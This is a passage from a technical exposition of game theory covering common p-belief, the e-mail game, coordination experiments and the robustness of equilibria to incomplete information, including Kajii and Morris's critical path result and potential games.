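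Students also earned more by departing from the equilibrium when the standard deviation was 1, averaging 34.54 tokens per round instead of the 23.62 they would have earned by following it. When the standard deviation was 20, they averaged 29.71, slightly less than the 31.44 they would have earned by following the equilibrium.

Szkup and Trevino found similarly efficient cutoffs with accurate signals when they rematched students at random every round, so trust built over 50 rounds with the same partner probably doesn't explain the earlier pairs' cutoffs. The exact cutoffs may not carry over to a market or a crowd, because pairs coordinate more easily than larger groups.

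To explain the results, they add what they call *sentiments* to the model, a bias in each player's belief about the other that shifts from pessimism to optimism as signals become more accurate. They chose this assumption after seeing the first results, so it is unsurprising that it fits them. The sessions with reported beliefs are a fairer test, and the beliefs shifted in the assumed direction. It remains unclear why accuracy should have that effect. They also tried several existing models of imperfect reasoning and error, most of which still predict that the cutoff moves towards 36 as the noise disappears. A model in which players reason only a few steps ahead could fit the data, but only if what players assume about the most naive participants changes with signal accuracy in a way that is hard to justify.

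## Common p-belief and the conditions under which strict equilibria survive

In the e-mail game, the players can coordinate on B with a single message but not with a long exchange of confirmations. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, found that common *p*-belief explains the difference. Even an unreliable messenger can produce common *p*-belief, which is enough for any strict equilibrium to survive when *p* is close to 1.

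### Two definitions and why they agree

A player *p-believes* an event if she gives it a probability of at least *p*, given her information. An event is *common p-belief* if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes it, and so on without end.

A second definition requires only two checks, rather than one for each of infinitely many levels of belief. An event F is *p-evident* if everyone *p*-believes F whenever F happens. An event E is common *p*-belief in a given state if some *p*-evident event F happens there and everyone *p*-believes E whenever F happens.

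In the e-mail game with one message and no confirmations, let F be the event that the message arrives. When F occurs, player 2 knows it and player 1 believes it with probability 0.99, so F is 0.99-evident. Both players also know that the state is b, so state b is common 0.99-belief whenever the message arrives.

To see that the two definitions agree, suppose that F is a *p*-evident event and that everyone *p*-believes E whenever F happens. Because F is *p*-evident, everyone gives F a probability of at least *p* whenever it happens. F guarantees that everyone *p*-believes E, so everyone also gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone's *p*-believing E, which is the second level. The same step gives each higher level in turn.

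For the other direction, suppose every level holds, and let F be the event that they all do. We need to show that F is *p*-evident. Players know their own beliefs, so a player who gives positive probability to everyone *p*-believing E must *p*-believe E herself. Each level therefore implies the one before it, and the levels shrink towards F. When F happens, each player gives every level probability at least *p*. The probability she gives to F is the limit of those probabilities, so it is at least *p* too.

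Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, extended this equivalence to continuous signals like those in global games.

### What happens to a strict equilibrium

In a strict equilibrium, each player's action remains a best response even with some doubt about whether the others will play their part. In the A/B game, B is a best response as long as the other player chooses B with probability at least 3/5, so (B, B) is 3/5-dominant. By the same test, (A, A) is 2/5-dominant. Every strict equilibrium of a finite game is *p*-dominant for some *p* below 1.

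Now take a game of incomplete information in which the payoffs may differ from the original ones. Let F be the event that the original payoffs are common *p*-belief, with each player certain of her own. If a profile is *p*-dominant in the original game, the new game has an equilibrium in which the players choose it whenever F happens. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, gives a short proof:

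1. Oblige every player who *p*-believes F to play her part in the profile, and leave everyone else free. The game with this restriction has an equilibrium.
2. The free players are already choosing their best responses.
3. A player under the obligation gives F a probability of at least *p*. When F happens, everyone else is under the obligation as well. She therefore expects the others to play their parts with probability at least *p*, and her own part is a best response. She would choose it without being obliged to.

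If F has probability 0.98, the players follow the original equilibrium at least 98 per cent of the time. This happened in the variant with the alarm, where F is the event that the column player is ordinary and the alarm is silent. The row player is then certain of F, and the column player gives it a probability of about 0.99, far above the 0.6 that B requires. However, the theorem guarantees only that *some* equilibrium has this property, and the variant has another in which everyone chooses A.

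The e-mail game fails the condition. Let F be any event in which both players *q*-believe that the state is b, and consider the case in F where the computers send the fewest messages. The player left waiting thinks it slightly more likely, as before, that the exchange ended one message earlier, in which case F did not happen. She gives F a probability of at most

$$\frac{1-e}{2-e}.$$

(If the missing message was the first one, player 2 thinks the state is probably a, so this case can't belong to F.) F is therefore not *q*-evident for any *q* above this bound. At the bound itself, the event that the first message arrives is *q*-evident. So with *e* = 0.01, state b is common *q*-belief only for *q* up to about 0.497, however many messages get through. More reliable computers raise this limit towards one half but never past it, and B requires a *q* of 0.6. When the loss from choosing B alone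 is 1 instead of 3, B requires only 1/3, so it survives.

### Equilibria that are not strict

In state a of the e-mail game, (B, B) is an equilibrium but not a strict one, because a player who switches to A gets the same payoff. If the opponent chooses A, A is better than B by 5 units. Suppose each player has a 1 per cent chance of being committed to A. An ordinary player then strictly prefers A whatever she expects from an ordinary opponent, so (B, B) is no longer an equilibrium for ordinary players, even though the payoffs are common 0.99-belief whenever both players are ordinary.

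The equilibrium survives if we allow players to make slightly suboptimal choices. Each ordinary player loses only 0.05 by choosing B. More generally, if nobody can gain more than *D* by changing actions in the original game, a player who is 99 per cent sure that the others will follow the old equilibrium can gain at most 0.01 × *D* by deviating. Common *p*-belief with *p* near 1 therefore preserves strict equilibria exactly and other equilibria approximately.

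### Why infinitely many levels of near-certainty may not be enough

In the e-mail game, the players have many levels of knowledge about state b, but only finitely many. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) shows that even near-certainty at every level might not make coordination safe, depending on how we construct the levels.

An event is *iterated p-belief* if player 1 *p*-believes it, *p*-believes that player 2 *p*-believes it, *p*-believes that player 2 *p*-believes that player 1 *p*-believes it, and so on, and the same holds for player 2. Iterated *p*-belief is equivalent to common *p*-belief when *p* is 1 and weaker when *p* is below 1.

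One of his examples has six equally likely states. Player 1's information cells are {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, and player 2's are {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. Take *p* = 0.6, let the event be {1, 2, 3}, and suppose the true state is 3. Player 2 thinks that states 1, 3 and 4 are equally likely. He gives probability 2/3 to each of these:

- the event itself, which happens in states 1 and 3;
- player 1 believing the event, which she also does in states 1 and 3;
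- player 1 believing that he believes it, which she does in states 3 and 4.

All further levels also hold in state 3, so there is iterated 0.6-belief in the event in that state. But player 2 assigns probability only 1/3 to the last two claims both being true, because that happens only in state 3. Common *p*-belief requires player 2 to believe them jointly, so it fails at the third level. The two conditions can differ because a person can be fairly sure of each of many claims and still doubt that all of them are true.

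With enough states, the gap between iterated and common *p*-belief can be arbitrarily large. For any *r* and *p* with 1/2 < *r* ≤ *p* < 1, Morris constructs an event that is almost always iterated *p*-belief but never common *r*-belief. He applies this to a game in which A yields 0 and B yields 9 or −10, so a player should choose B only if the probability of getting 9 is at least 10/19. Rational players who commonly believe in each other's rationality never choose B, even though the payoffs are very likely to be iterated *p*-belief for a *p* very close to 1. The same construction rules out B in the A/B game, where the probability needed to choose B is higher.

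Iterated *p*-belief and common *p*-belief differ greatly only when the information structure is rather exotic. With *n* states, iterated *p*-belief implies common belief at the level 1 − 2ⁿ(1 − *p*), so for a fixed number of states, sufficiently strong iterated belief ensures strong common belief. For an event to be iterated 0.999-belief but not common 0.501-belief, there must be at least 9 states. Morris's construction uses about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states, and he describes both numbers as very loose bounds on the minimum needed.

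### Where common p-belief comes from

Public events are the obvious source of common p-belief, but each person's confidence that everyone else noticed falls quickly as the group grows. Suppose that each person in a room independently misses an announcement with probability 0.01. In a group of 10, someone who heard it believes with probability of about 0.91 that everyone else did too. In a group of 100, that probability is 0.37, which is too low for any plan that needs everyone to take part and requires each person to be at least 0.6 confident that the others heard.

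Extra private information can destroy common *p*-belief. In another of Morris's examples, chance draws a whole number from 0 upwards, with each number slightly less likely than the one before. If the probability of 0 is 0.01 and neither player learns anything, it is common 0.99-belief that the number isn't 0. Suppose instead that player 1 learns which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains the number, and player 2 learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on contains it. Both are better informed, but it is never common *p*-belief, for any *p* of one half or more, that the number isn't 0. If the number is 0 or 1, player 2 thinks 0 slightly more likely, so she doesn't *p*-believe that it isn't 0. If it is 1 or 2, player 1 thinks 1 slightly more likely, so she doesn't *p*-believe that player 2 *p*-believes it. The same reasoning extends to every higher number, as it does in the e-mail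 game.

Small measurement errors have a similar effect. Kajii and Morris consider two people who each observe a point on a circle, with the second observation uniformly distributed within a distance ε of the first. If ε is 0, they see the same point, and any fact about its location is common *p*-belief whenever it is true. If ε is small but positive, the claim that both observations lie outside some short stretch of the circle is never common *p*-belief for any *p* above one half. Someone who sees a point just outside the stretch can't be confident that the other person's point is also outside it. Each further level of belief widens the range of points where such doubt arises by (2*p* − 1)ε on each side, until the range covers the whole circle.

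Liang (2016), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played by Statisticians*, models players who learn about their payoffs from the same data but may draw different conclusions. It is common knowledge that every player's prediction comes from a shared set of plausible inference methods. With enough data, all the methods give nearly the same answer, so the players are commonly certain that the payoffs are close to the true ones. Under these assumptions, the probability that a Nash equilibrium persists approaches 1 as the data grows if and only if the equilibrium is strict. A strict equilibrium survives any sufficiently small error in the payoffs. In a non-strict equilibrium, some player is indifferent between the equilibrium action and another, and some plausible belief can make the other action better, however much data there is.

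In Liang's example, two farmers decide whether to switch to a new grain. A farmer who keeps the old grain gets 1/2, and one who switches alone gets 0. If both switch, each gets 1 when the yield is high and −1 when it is low. The yield is high when growing conditions, such as soil and light, lie within certain ranges that the farmers don't know. They have both seen the same trial harvests elsewhere.

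Suppose only one condition matters, half of its possible values are favourable, and the farmers' own farms lie in the middle of the favourable range. Once the farmers have seen good harvests at values on both sides of their own, every range that fits the data includes their farms, so switching is rationalizable whichever range they infer. By Liang's formula, the probability of this is about 56 per cent after 5 trials, 89 per cent after 10 and 99 per cent after 20. The farmers need more trials if more conditions matter or if they allow more ways of reading the data. In all games, an equilibrium needs less data when players would lose more by leaving it.

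### Whether anyone ever has common knowledge

There is a simple argument that real people never have common knowledge of anything substantial. Common knowledge requires that no one has any doubt, at any level, about what the others know. If one person thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that another wasn't listening to an announcement, the announcement isn't common knowledge, and people can always have such doubts. Even if everyone is certain that all will hear it, they still lack common knowledge if they are unsure exactly when. Each person must allow that the others may hear it slightly later than she did, and that they may think the same about her.

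Some philosophers reply that nobody has to hold infinitely many separate beliefs, because a single fact, such as everyone sitting around the same table, can imply all the levels at once. This addresses the worry about the limits of the human mind, but not the doubt about whether everyone is paying attention. A better reply is to weaken the requirement to common *p*-belief, which allows for doubt of up to 1 − *p* at each level and is still enough for a strict equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes such approximate notions as more plausible models of what people know where strict common knowledge seems impossible.

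The argument therefore only slightly weakens predictions that rest on strict equilibria and public events. It is a stronger objection to treating any widely shared fact as common knowledge, because common *p*-belief can also fail, and how often people have it in ordinary life is an empirical question.

### When two patterns of information are close

The same idea shows when a small change in what players know can have only a small effect. A small change in information has only a small effect on one person deciding alone, but Monderer and Samet (1996), in *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that this may not be true in a game.

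In their example, a whole number, which may be negative, is drawn at random, with numbers far from 0 very unlikely. Each player chooses Even, Odd or Cooperate. A player who chooses Even gets 6 if the number is even and 0 if it is odd, whatever the other player does, and Odd does the reverse. A player who chooses Cooperate gets 4 if the other player does too, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 learns only which pair the number is in, such as {0, 1} or {2, 3}. Player 2 also learns only a pair, but the pairs are shifted by one, such as {−1, 0} or {1, 2}. Each player thinks even and odd are about equally likely, so choosing Even or Odd gives an expected payoff of about 3. This is less than the 4 from cooperating when the other player does, so it is an equilibrium for both players always to cooperate.

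Suppose player 1 can now tell 1,000 from 1,001, a distinction that will almost never matter. At 1,000 she takes the sure 6 from Even. When player 2 learns that the number is 999 or 1,000, he thinks it about 50 per cent likely that she has stopped cooperating. Cooperating is then worth at most about 2 to him, so he stops too. Player 1 therefore stops at 998 and 999, and so on through all the numbers. In the only equilibrium, nobody ever cooperates. Even if players may fall up to 0.1 short of their best-response payoff in each situation, the probability of cooperation never exceeds 0.04. Cooperation survives only if the allowance applies to the average payoff over all situations, because a large mistake at 1,000 barely lowers that average.

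Monderer and Samet therefore count two information structures as close only if it is very likely that the players have common (1 − ε)-belief that everyone's information is nearly the same in both. Approximate equilibria, with the stricter allowance that applies in each situation, then have nearly the same payoffs in both. Kajii and Morris (1998) reached a similar condition by holding the players' possible types fixed and varying the prior. Kambhampati (2025), in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge*, proved their conjecture that the two notions agree once the types are matched up properly. When the distances are small, a distance of ε in Monderer and Samet's sense implies a distance of at most ε in Kajii and Morris's, and a distance of ε in Kajii and Morris's sense implies at most (N + 1)ε in Monderer and Samet's, where N is the number of players.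 All this work uses approximate equilibrium because, by a result Kambhampati cites, no two different information structures would count as close if players had to optimise exactly.

### Agreement and conflict need less

In 1976 Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Monderer and Samet showed that if the probabilities are only common *p*-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the bound to 1 − *p*.

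The proof uses the *p*-evident event behind the common belief and compares two sets of situations, those in which the first person *p*-believes that event and those in which the second does. Given either set, the other has probability at least *p*. Each person's probability is therefore an average that puts a weight of at least *p* on the situations in both sets. The two averages can differ only because of the remaining situations, which have a weight of at most 1 − *p*.

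No smaller bound is possible. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. The first person can't tell state 1 from state 2, and the second can't tell state 2 from state 3. In state 2, the first is certain that the state is 1 or 2, and the second gives that event a probability of 0.9. These two probabilities are common 0.9-belief, and they differ by exactly 0.1.

Morris showed that approximate agreement needs even less than common *p*-belief. It is guaranteed when the two probabilities would be common *p*-belief if each person ignored some of her information. This condition holds whenever the pair of probabilities was likely enough in advance, so large disagreements can be ruled out even when the pattern of information prevents coordination.

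In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player's own near-certainty about the state has almost the same effect as common knowledge of it. *Value-Based Distance Between the Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2019) measures the distance between two information structures by the most that switching between them can change the value of any zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1. The value is the average payoff the first player can guarantee herself. If each player is very likely to be nearly certain of the true state, the value is almost the same as if the state had been announced publicly.

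This is because each player can act on her best guess of the state and play the strategy that guarantees her the most in that state. If she guesses correctly, she gets that guarantee whatever her opponent does or believes, and if she is wrong, she loses at most 2. In the e-mail game's information structure, player 2 would guess wrong only when the state is b and the first message is lost, which happens with probability of about 0.005. The missing confirmations would therefore change the value of a zero-sum game by at most about 0.01. As Gensbittel and colleagues point out, players can benefit from common knowledge only if their interests are at least partly aligned.

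Beliefs about beliefs can still matter in zero-sum games when players remain uncertain about the state. The same paper constructs a sequence of information structures in which, for every *n*, all structures from the *n*th onwards agree on the first *n* levels of belief. Yet for any two structures in the sequence, there is a zero-sum game whose value differs between them by at least a fixed amount.

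## Equilibria that survive every small doubt about payoffs

Common *p*-belief protects a strict equilibrium, but an analyst can use that result only if she knows what the players believe about one another. Often she knows only that her description of the payoffs is very probably right. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, asked which equilibria she can still rely on, whatever information the players have.

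An *ε-elaboration* of a game has the same players and actions. With probability 1 − ε, every player has the original payoffs and knows that she has them. In the remaining cases the payoffs can be anything. An equilibrium is *robust to incomplete information* if every elaboration with a small enough ε has an equilibrium in which each combination of actions has nearly the same probability, averaged over all states, as it does in the original equilibrium.

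The test is strict because it covers every elaboration, including those with very strange patterns of information, but it requires each elaboration to have only one equilibrium of the right kind.

The equilibrium (B, B) of the A/B game does not survive every small doubt about payoffs. A variant of the e-mail game proves this, though the e-mail game itself doesn't quite, because state a is more likely than not there. In the variant, each whole number *n* from 0 upwards is drawn with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. Player 2 is committed to A if *n* is 0, and all other payoffs are those of the A/B game. Player 1 learns which of the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on contains *n*. Player 2 learns whether *n* is 0 and, if not, which of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains it. A player who learns a pair always thinks the lower number slightly more likely. Player 1 therefore chooses A at {0, 1}, which makes player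 2 choose A at {1, 2}, and so on for every later pair, so neither player ever chooses B, however small ε is.

### A unique equilibrium that fails

In the A/B game, contagion pushes the players from one equilibrium to another, but small doubts about payoffs can also upset a game with a single strict equilibrium, as in Kajii and Morris's *cyclic matching pennies*. Three players each choose Heads, Tails or Safe. Player 1's adversary is player 3, player 3's is player 2, and player 2's is player 1. Safe always yields 1/4. A player who chooses Heads or Tails gets 1 if her adversary chooses the opposite face, −1 if he chooses the same one, and 0 if he chooses Safe.

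Everyone choosing Safe is a strict equilibrium, because a player who deviates gets 0 instead of 1/4. It is the only equilibrium. Suppose player 1 sometimes chose Heads but never Tails. Player 2 would then get at most 0 from Heads, so he would never choose it. For the same reason, player 3 would never choose Tails, and player 1 would then never choose Heads, which contradicts the assumption. Suppose instead that player 1 sometimes chose Heads and sometimes Tails. Both would have to give her the same payoff, which requires player 3 to choose them equally often. But then each gives her 0, and Safe is better.

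Now draw a state from 0, 1, 2 and so on, each slightly less likely than the one before, with states 0 and 1 having a total probability of ε. The players learn which of these sets contains the state:

- player 1: {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8} and so on;
- player 2: {0}, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on;
- player 3: {0, 1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and so on.

Player 2 is committed to Tails at {0}, and player 3 is committed to Heads at {0, 1}. All other payoffs are unchanged.

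At {0, 1, 2}, player 1 thinks it more than 2/3 likely that the state is 0 or 1, where player 3 shows Heads. Tails therefore pays her more than 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which beats Safe. At {1, 2, 3}, player 2 thinks it more than 2/3 likely that the state is 1 or 2, where player 1 shows Tails, so he shows Heads. Player 3 then shows Tails at {2, 3, 4}, player 1 shows Heads at {3, 4, 5}, and the reasoning continues through all the states. It gives the only equilibrium:

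| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | T | T | T | H | H | H | T |
| Player 2 | T | H | H | H | T | T | T |
| Player 3 | H | H | T | T | T | H | H |

The pattern repeats every six states, and no player ever chooses Safe. As ε shrinks, the six combinations in which the players don't all show the same face each approach a probability of 1/6. Each player's average payoff approaches 1/3, which is more than they get in the equilibrium that the doubt eliminated.

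Safe stays ruled out when the payoffs change slightly. At every step the best action beats the next best by at least 1/12, so the same chain of reasoning works in any game whose payoffs all lie within 1/24 of these. Letting players settle for slightly less than their best payoff helped with the non-strict equilibria in the previous section, but it doesn't help here, because players would have to accept a loss of at least 1/12 in each situation, however small ε is.

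The new pattern of play isn't a robust prediction either. If states 0, 6, 12 and so on become slightly more likely, the players' choices in each state stay the same but the average moves away from 1/6 each. In this game, the analyst can't predict average behaviour without knowing more about the players' information.

### Why a unique correlated equilibrium survives

The limiting behaviour in that example is a correlated equilibrium of cyclic matching pennies, with the state as the mediator. Limiting behaviour is a correlated equilibrium in every game. In any equilibrium of an ε-elaboration, a player could adopt a rule that replaces some of her actions with others, such as playing T whenever she would have played H. The rule can't benefit her when she has the original payoffs, because she is already choosing a best response. She has other payoffs with probability at most ε, so the rule can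 raise her average payoff, measured in the original payoffs, by at most ε*M*, where *M* is the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs.

Average behaviour is therefore almost a correlated equilibrium, and as ε shrinks it can converge only to an exact one. If the game has just one correlated equilibrium, average behaviour must approach it in every equilibrium of every elaboration. This is more than robustness requires, and it is why a unique correlated equilibrium also satisfied the stricter of Dekel and Gul's two requirements. No game with several correlated equilibria has this property, because *Robustness to Incomplete Information* (Oyama, 2023) shows that each of them is the limit of average behaviour in some sequence of elaborations.

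Having only one correlated equilibrium is a strong condition, but several familiar kinds of game meet it, including two-player zero-sum games with a single Nash equilibrium and games in which repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions leaves a single outcome.

Ordinary matching pennies is one of the latter, and it shows how much the word "average" matters. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they don't. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses Heads or Tails with equal probability. Suppose we use the same elaboration as for the A/B game above, except that player 2 is now committed to Heads when *n* is 0. At {0, 1}, player 1 thinks 0 slightly more likely, so she shows Heads. Player 2 therefore shows Tails at {1, 2}, player 1 shows Tails at {2, 3}, and player 2 shows Heads at {3, 4}, after which the cycle repeats.

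With ε = 0.01, the four combinations of faces have probabilities of about 0.254, 0.251, 0.249 and 0.246, so an observer who sees only the totals would think that both players were tossing coins, even though neither randomises in any state. The equilibrium therefore predicts the frequencies well but is a poor guide to what each type does.

### How far doubt can spread

We need a different argument for the A/B game because it has many correlated equilibria. (A, A) is 0.4-dominant, so if the usual payoffs are common 0.4-belief, both players choose A in some equilibrium. The analyst knows only that the payoffs are the usual ones with probability 1 − ε, so she must work out how that probability is related to the probability of common 0.4-belief.

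Kajii and Morris supply one, which they call the *critical path result*. It allows each player *i* to have a different threshold *p*ᵢ. Let *E* be the event that all players have the original payoffs and know that they do. If the thresholds add up to less than 1, the probability that *E* is common *p*-belief is at least

$$1-\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\min_i p_i}{1-\sum_i p_i}.$$

With two thresholds of 0.4, the fraction is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the usual payoffs are common 0.4-belief with probability at least 1 − 3ε. If ε is 0.01, every elaboration has an equilibrium in which the players choose (A, A) at least 97 per cent of the time.

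The 3 comes from counting how far doubt can travel. The states outside *E* have probability ε. Suppose that in some situation a player gives *E* a probability below 0.4. At least 0.6 of the probability in that situation then lies outside *E*, so for every 0.6 of bad states it contains, it can spoil at most 0.4 of good ones. The first step therefore spoils states with a probability of at most (2/3)ε. Those states can make the other player doubtful in turn, but again they can spoil at most 2/3 of their own probability. The total is

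$$\varepsilon\left(1+\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{4}{9}+\cdots\right)=3\varepsilon.$$

In this chain, all the doubt passes back and forth between the players along a single path. Kajii and Morris used linear programming to prove that no other arrangement can do more damage, and that some information structures come arbitrarily close to doing this much.

For (B, B) the thresholds are 0.6, so at each step doubt can spread to new states with up to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the total probability of those added in the step before. The doubt can therefore reach every state. Whenever the thresholds add up to 1 or more, an event can have probability arbitrarily close to 1 and still never be common *p*-belief.

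### What happens without a common prior

The critical path result requires a common prior, because it relies on comparing the probabilities that different players assign to the same states. An example from Kajii and Morris, adapted to the A/B game, shows how the result fails without one.

Chance picks a number from 1 to 2,000. Player 1 thinks each odd number is 99 times as likely as each even number, and player 2 thinks the opposite. Player 1 learns only which of the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4}, ..., {1999, 2000} contains the number. Player 2 learns only which of the sets {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, ..., {1998, 1999}, {2000} contains it. If the number is 1, player 2 is committed to B. Both players initially think this has a probability below 0.001. All other payoffs are the usual ones.

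At {1, 2}, player 1 is 99 per cent sure that the number is 1, so B is worth at least 1.95 to her and she chooses it. At {2, 3}, player 2 is 99 per cent sure that the number is 2, where player 1 chooses B, so he chooses B too. Repeating this argument up to 2,000 shows that both players choose B everywhere. They therefore never play (A, A), even though it survives every small doubt under a common prior.

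Oyama and Tercieux later proved that, without a common prior, an equilibrium of almost any game is robust only if it is the game's only rationalizable outcome. The value of (A, A) as a prediction therefore depends on the common prior assumption, which Dekel and Gul, among others, doubt.

### Games with two players and two actions

With a common prior, these results settle almost every two-by-two game. Kajii and Morris divide them into three cases, and each has exactly one robust equilibrium:

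- If the game has one equilibrium without randomisation, at least one player has a dominant action. Her threshold is 0 and the other player's is below 1, so the equilibrium is robust.
- If it has two, the risk-dominant one is robust. When the players' payoffs differ, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. In the A/B game the products are 3 × 3 = 9 for (A, A) and 2 × 2 = 4 for (B, B).
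- If it has none, as in matching pennies, the equilibrium in which both players randomise is the only correlated equilibrium, so it is robust.

The exceptions are knife-edge cases. Suppose the penalty for choosing B alone is 2 instead of 3, so that A and B are equally risky. Introducing doubt through a type committed to A then makes everyone choose A, while introducing it through a type committed to B makes everyone choose B, so no equilibrium survives both elaborations.

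Global games also select the risk-dominant equilibrium, but they cover only doubt that comes from noisy signals. The critical path result shows that, under a common prior, no other kind of small doubt about payoffs rules that equilibrium out.

The robustness of (A, A) doesn't mean that people will choose A. No small doubt about payoffs can rule (A, A) out, but the players still may not expect it. (B, B) remains an equilibrium of the original game and of many elaborations, including the variant with the alarm. In Szkup and Trevino's experiment, most students chose the counterpart of B when they saw the payoffs exactly.

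When each player has a third action, even the only pure equilibrium of a two-player game can fail to survive small doubts about payoffs. In an example from Kajii and Morris, two players can play matching pennies, where the winner gets 12 and the loser 10, or choose a third action, X. They get 1 each if both choose X, and nothing if only one does.

(X, X) is a strict equilibrium, but X is a best response only for a player who thinks the other will choose X with probability at least 11/12. If one unlikely type avoids X, any player who thinks it at least half likely that she faces that type also avoids X. This avoidance spreads in the same way to all the other types, so no robust equilibrium of this game uses X.

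### Potential games

The condition that the thresholds add up to less than 1 becomes very restrictive as the number of players grows. Suppose that ten players each get 3 if all of them choose A, 2 if all of them choose B, and nothing otherwise. The equilibrium in which all choose A is 0.4-dominant, but ten thresholds of 0.4 add up to 4. To meet the condition, the payoff when all choose A would have to be more than nine times the payoff when all choose B, even though everyone does better when all choose A and a failed attempt at A is no worse than a failed attempt at B.

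Potential functions handle such cases. A game has a *potential* if, whenever one player alone changes action, a single function of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In the ten-player game, the players' common payoff is a potential. In the A/B game, the potential is 3 at (A, A), 2 at (B, B) and 0 when the players mismatch. For example, a player who switches from A to B when the other plays B raises both their own payoff and the potential by 2.

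Ui (1998) showed in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* that equilibria that maximise the potential are generically robust, in a slightly weaker sense than Kajii and Morris's. In the ten-player game, the equilibrium in which everyone chooses A therefore survives, even though its thresholds add up to 4.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in the A/B game when all the unusual types are committed ones:

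1. Hold the committed types' actions fixed, and choose actions for all the ordinary types so as to make the expected potential as high as possible. No ordinary type can then gain by changing her action, because her gain would also raise the potential. This is therefore an equilibrium.
2. If every ordinary type simply chose A, the expected potential would be at least 3(1 − ε). The equilibrium must do at least as well.
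3. Let *x* be the probability that the players choose (A, A) in this equilibrium. Every other outcome has a potential of at most 2, so the expected potential is at most 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 + *x*.
4. Hence 2 + *x* ≥ 3 − 3ε, and *x* is at least 1 − 3ε.

This is the same bound that the critical path result gave, although the argument never mentions beliefs about beliefs.

Many games have no potential. *Generalized potentials and robust sets of equilibria* (Morris and Ui, 2005) extends the method by using a function that assigns numbers to combinations of *sets* of actions. If a set gives the highest expected value under some belief about the others, it must contain a best response to that belief. The result may be a robust set of equilibria instead of a single one, which means that every nearby game has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. Every game has such a function if the sets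 are large enough, but large sets rule out little.

The method gives an almost complete answer for *binary-action supermodular games*. In these games each player chooses 0 or 1, and choosing 1 becomes more attractive when more of the others choose it. A *monotone potential* for the outcome in which everyone chooses 1 is a function *v* that is highest at that outcome and satisfies, for some positive constants λᵢ,

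$$\lambda_i\,[u_i(1,a_{-i})-u_i(0,a_{-i})]\;\ge\;v(1,a_{-i})-v(0,a_{-i}),$$

where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff and *a*₋ᵢ stands for what the others do. After rescaling, then, each player has at least as much reason to choose 1 as she would in a game whose potential is highest when everyone chooses 1. The existence of such a function makes the outcome robust. Oyama and Takahashi proved in 2020 that, except in knife-edge cases, the outcome is robust only if such a function exists.

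If the players are also interchangeable, the test is much simpler. In the robust equilibrium, everyone chooses the action that is best for a player who believes the number of others choosing 1 is equally likely to be anything from zero to all of them. Morris and Shin's shortcut for global games uses the same belief.

### When the original model already contains uncertainty

So far, the analyst's model has assumed that everyone knows the payoffs. In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2025) start from a model in which the players are already uncertain about them. They find that a robust outcome may then not be an equilibrium of the model in the usual sense.

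In one example, two states are equally likely and neither player learns anything about which one holds. Each player chooses α or β. In the first state, both get 1 if they choose the same action, and in the second, both get 1 if they choose different ones. Otherwise they get 0. Since the states are equally likely, every pair of actions gives each player 1/2 on average, so any behaviour is an equilibrium.

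The nearby game again draws a number *n* from 0 upwards, with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. The first state holds when *n* is odd, and the second when *n* is even and positive. When *n* is 0, α is dominant for player 1, and player 2 wants to choose a different action. Player 1 learns whether *n* is 0 and, if it is not, which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains it. Player 2 learns which of the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on contains it. Every pair except {0, 1} contains one number from each state, so a player who learns that *n* is in one of these pairs still thinks the two states are about equally likely.

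Player 1 chooses α at {0}, so player 2 chooses β at {0, 1}. At {1, 2}, player 1 thinks *n* is slightly more likely to be 1, where she should match him, so she chooses β. At {2, 3}, player 2 thinks *n* is slightly more likely to be 2, where he should differ from her, so he chooses α. Continuing in this way gives the only equilibrium, in which the players match whenever they should match and differ whenever they should differ. They get 1 every time, although neither has any useful idea which state holds.

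No equilibrium of the original model produces this outcome, because players who learn nothing about the state can't coordinate their actions with it. A mediator could produce it by giving the players recommendations that match in the first state and differ in the second. In either state, each player's recommendation is equally likely to be α or β, so it tells that player nothing about the state. Morris and Ui call such outcomes *belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibria*, and prove that this one is robust when the analyst also allows such outcomes in nearby games. It is also the only outcome that maximises the expected potential.

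This matters to an analyst who has measured what each player believes but not how the players' information is related. In her model, the players would seem unable to get more than 1/2 on average.

Suppose a game has a potential, and higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the others. Morris and Ui show that an ordinary equilibrium of such a game is robust if it is the only one that maximises the expected potential. They apply this to a version of a global game in which no signal makes either action dominant, so contagion cannot start within the model itself. The model can then have three equilibria in which nobody randomises, and in two of them players ignore their signals. In the robust one, players choose the risk-dominant action on each side of a cutoff signal, as they do in an ordinary global game.

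### How this differs from testing for trembles

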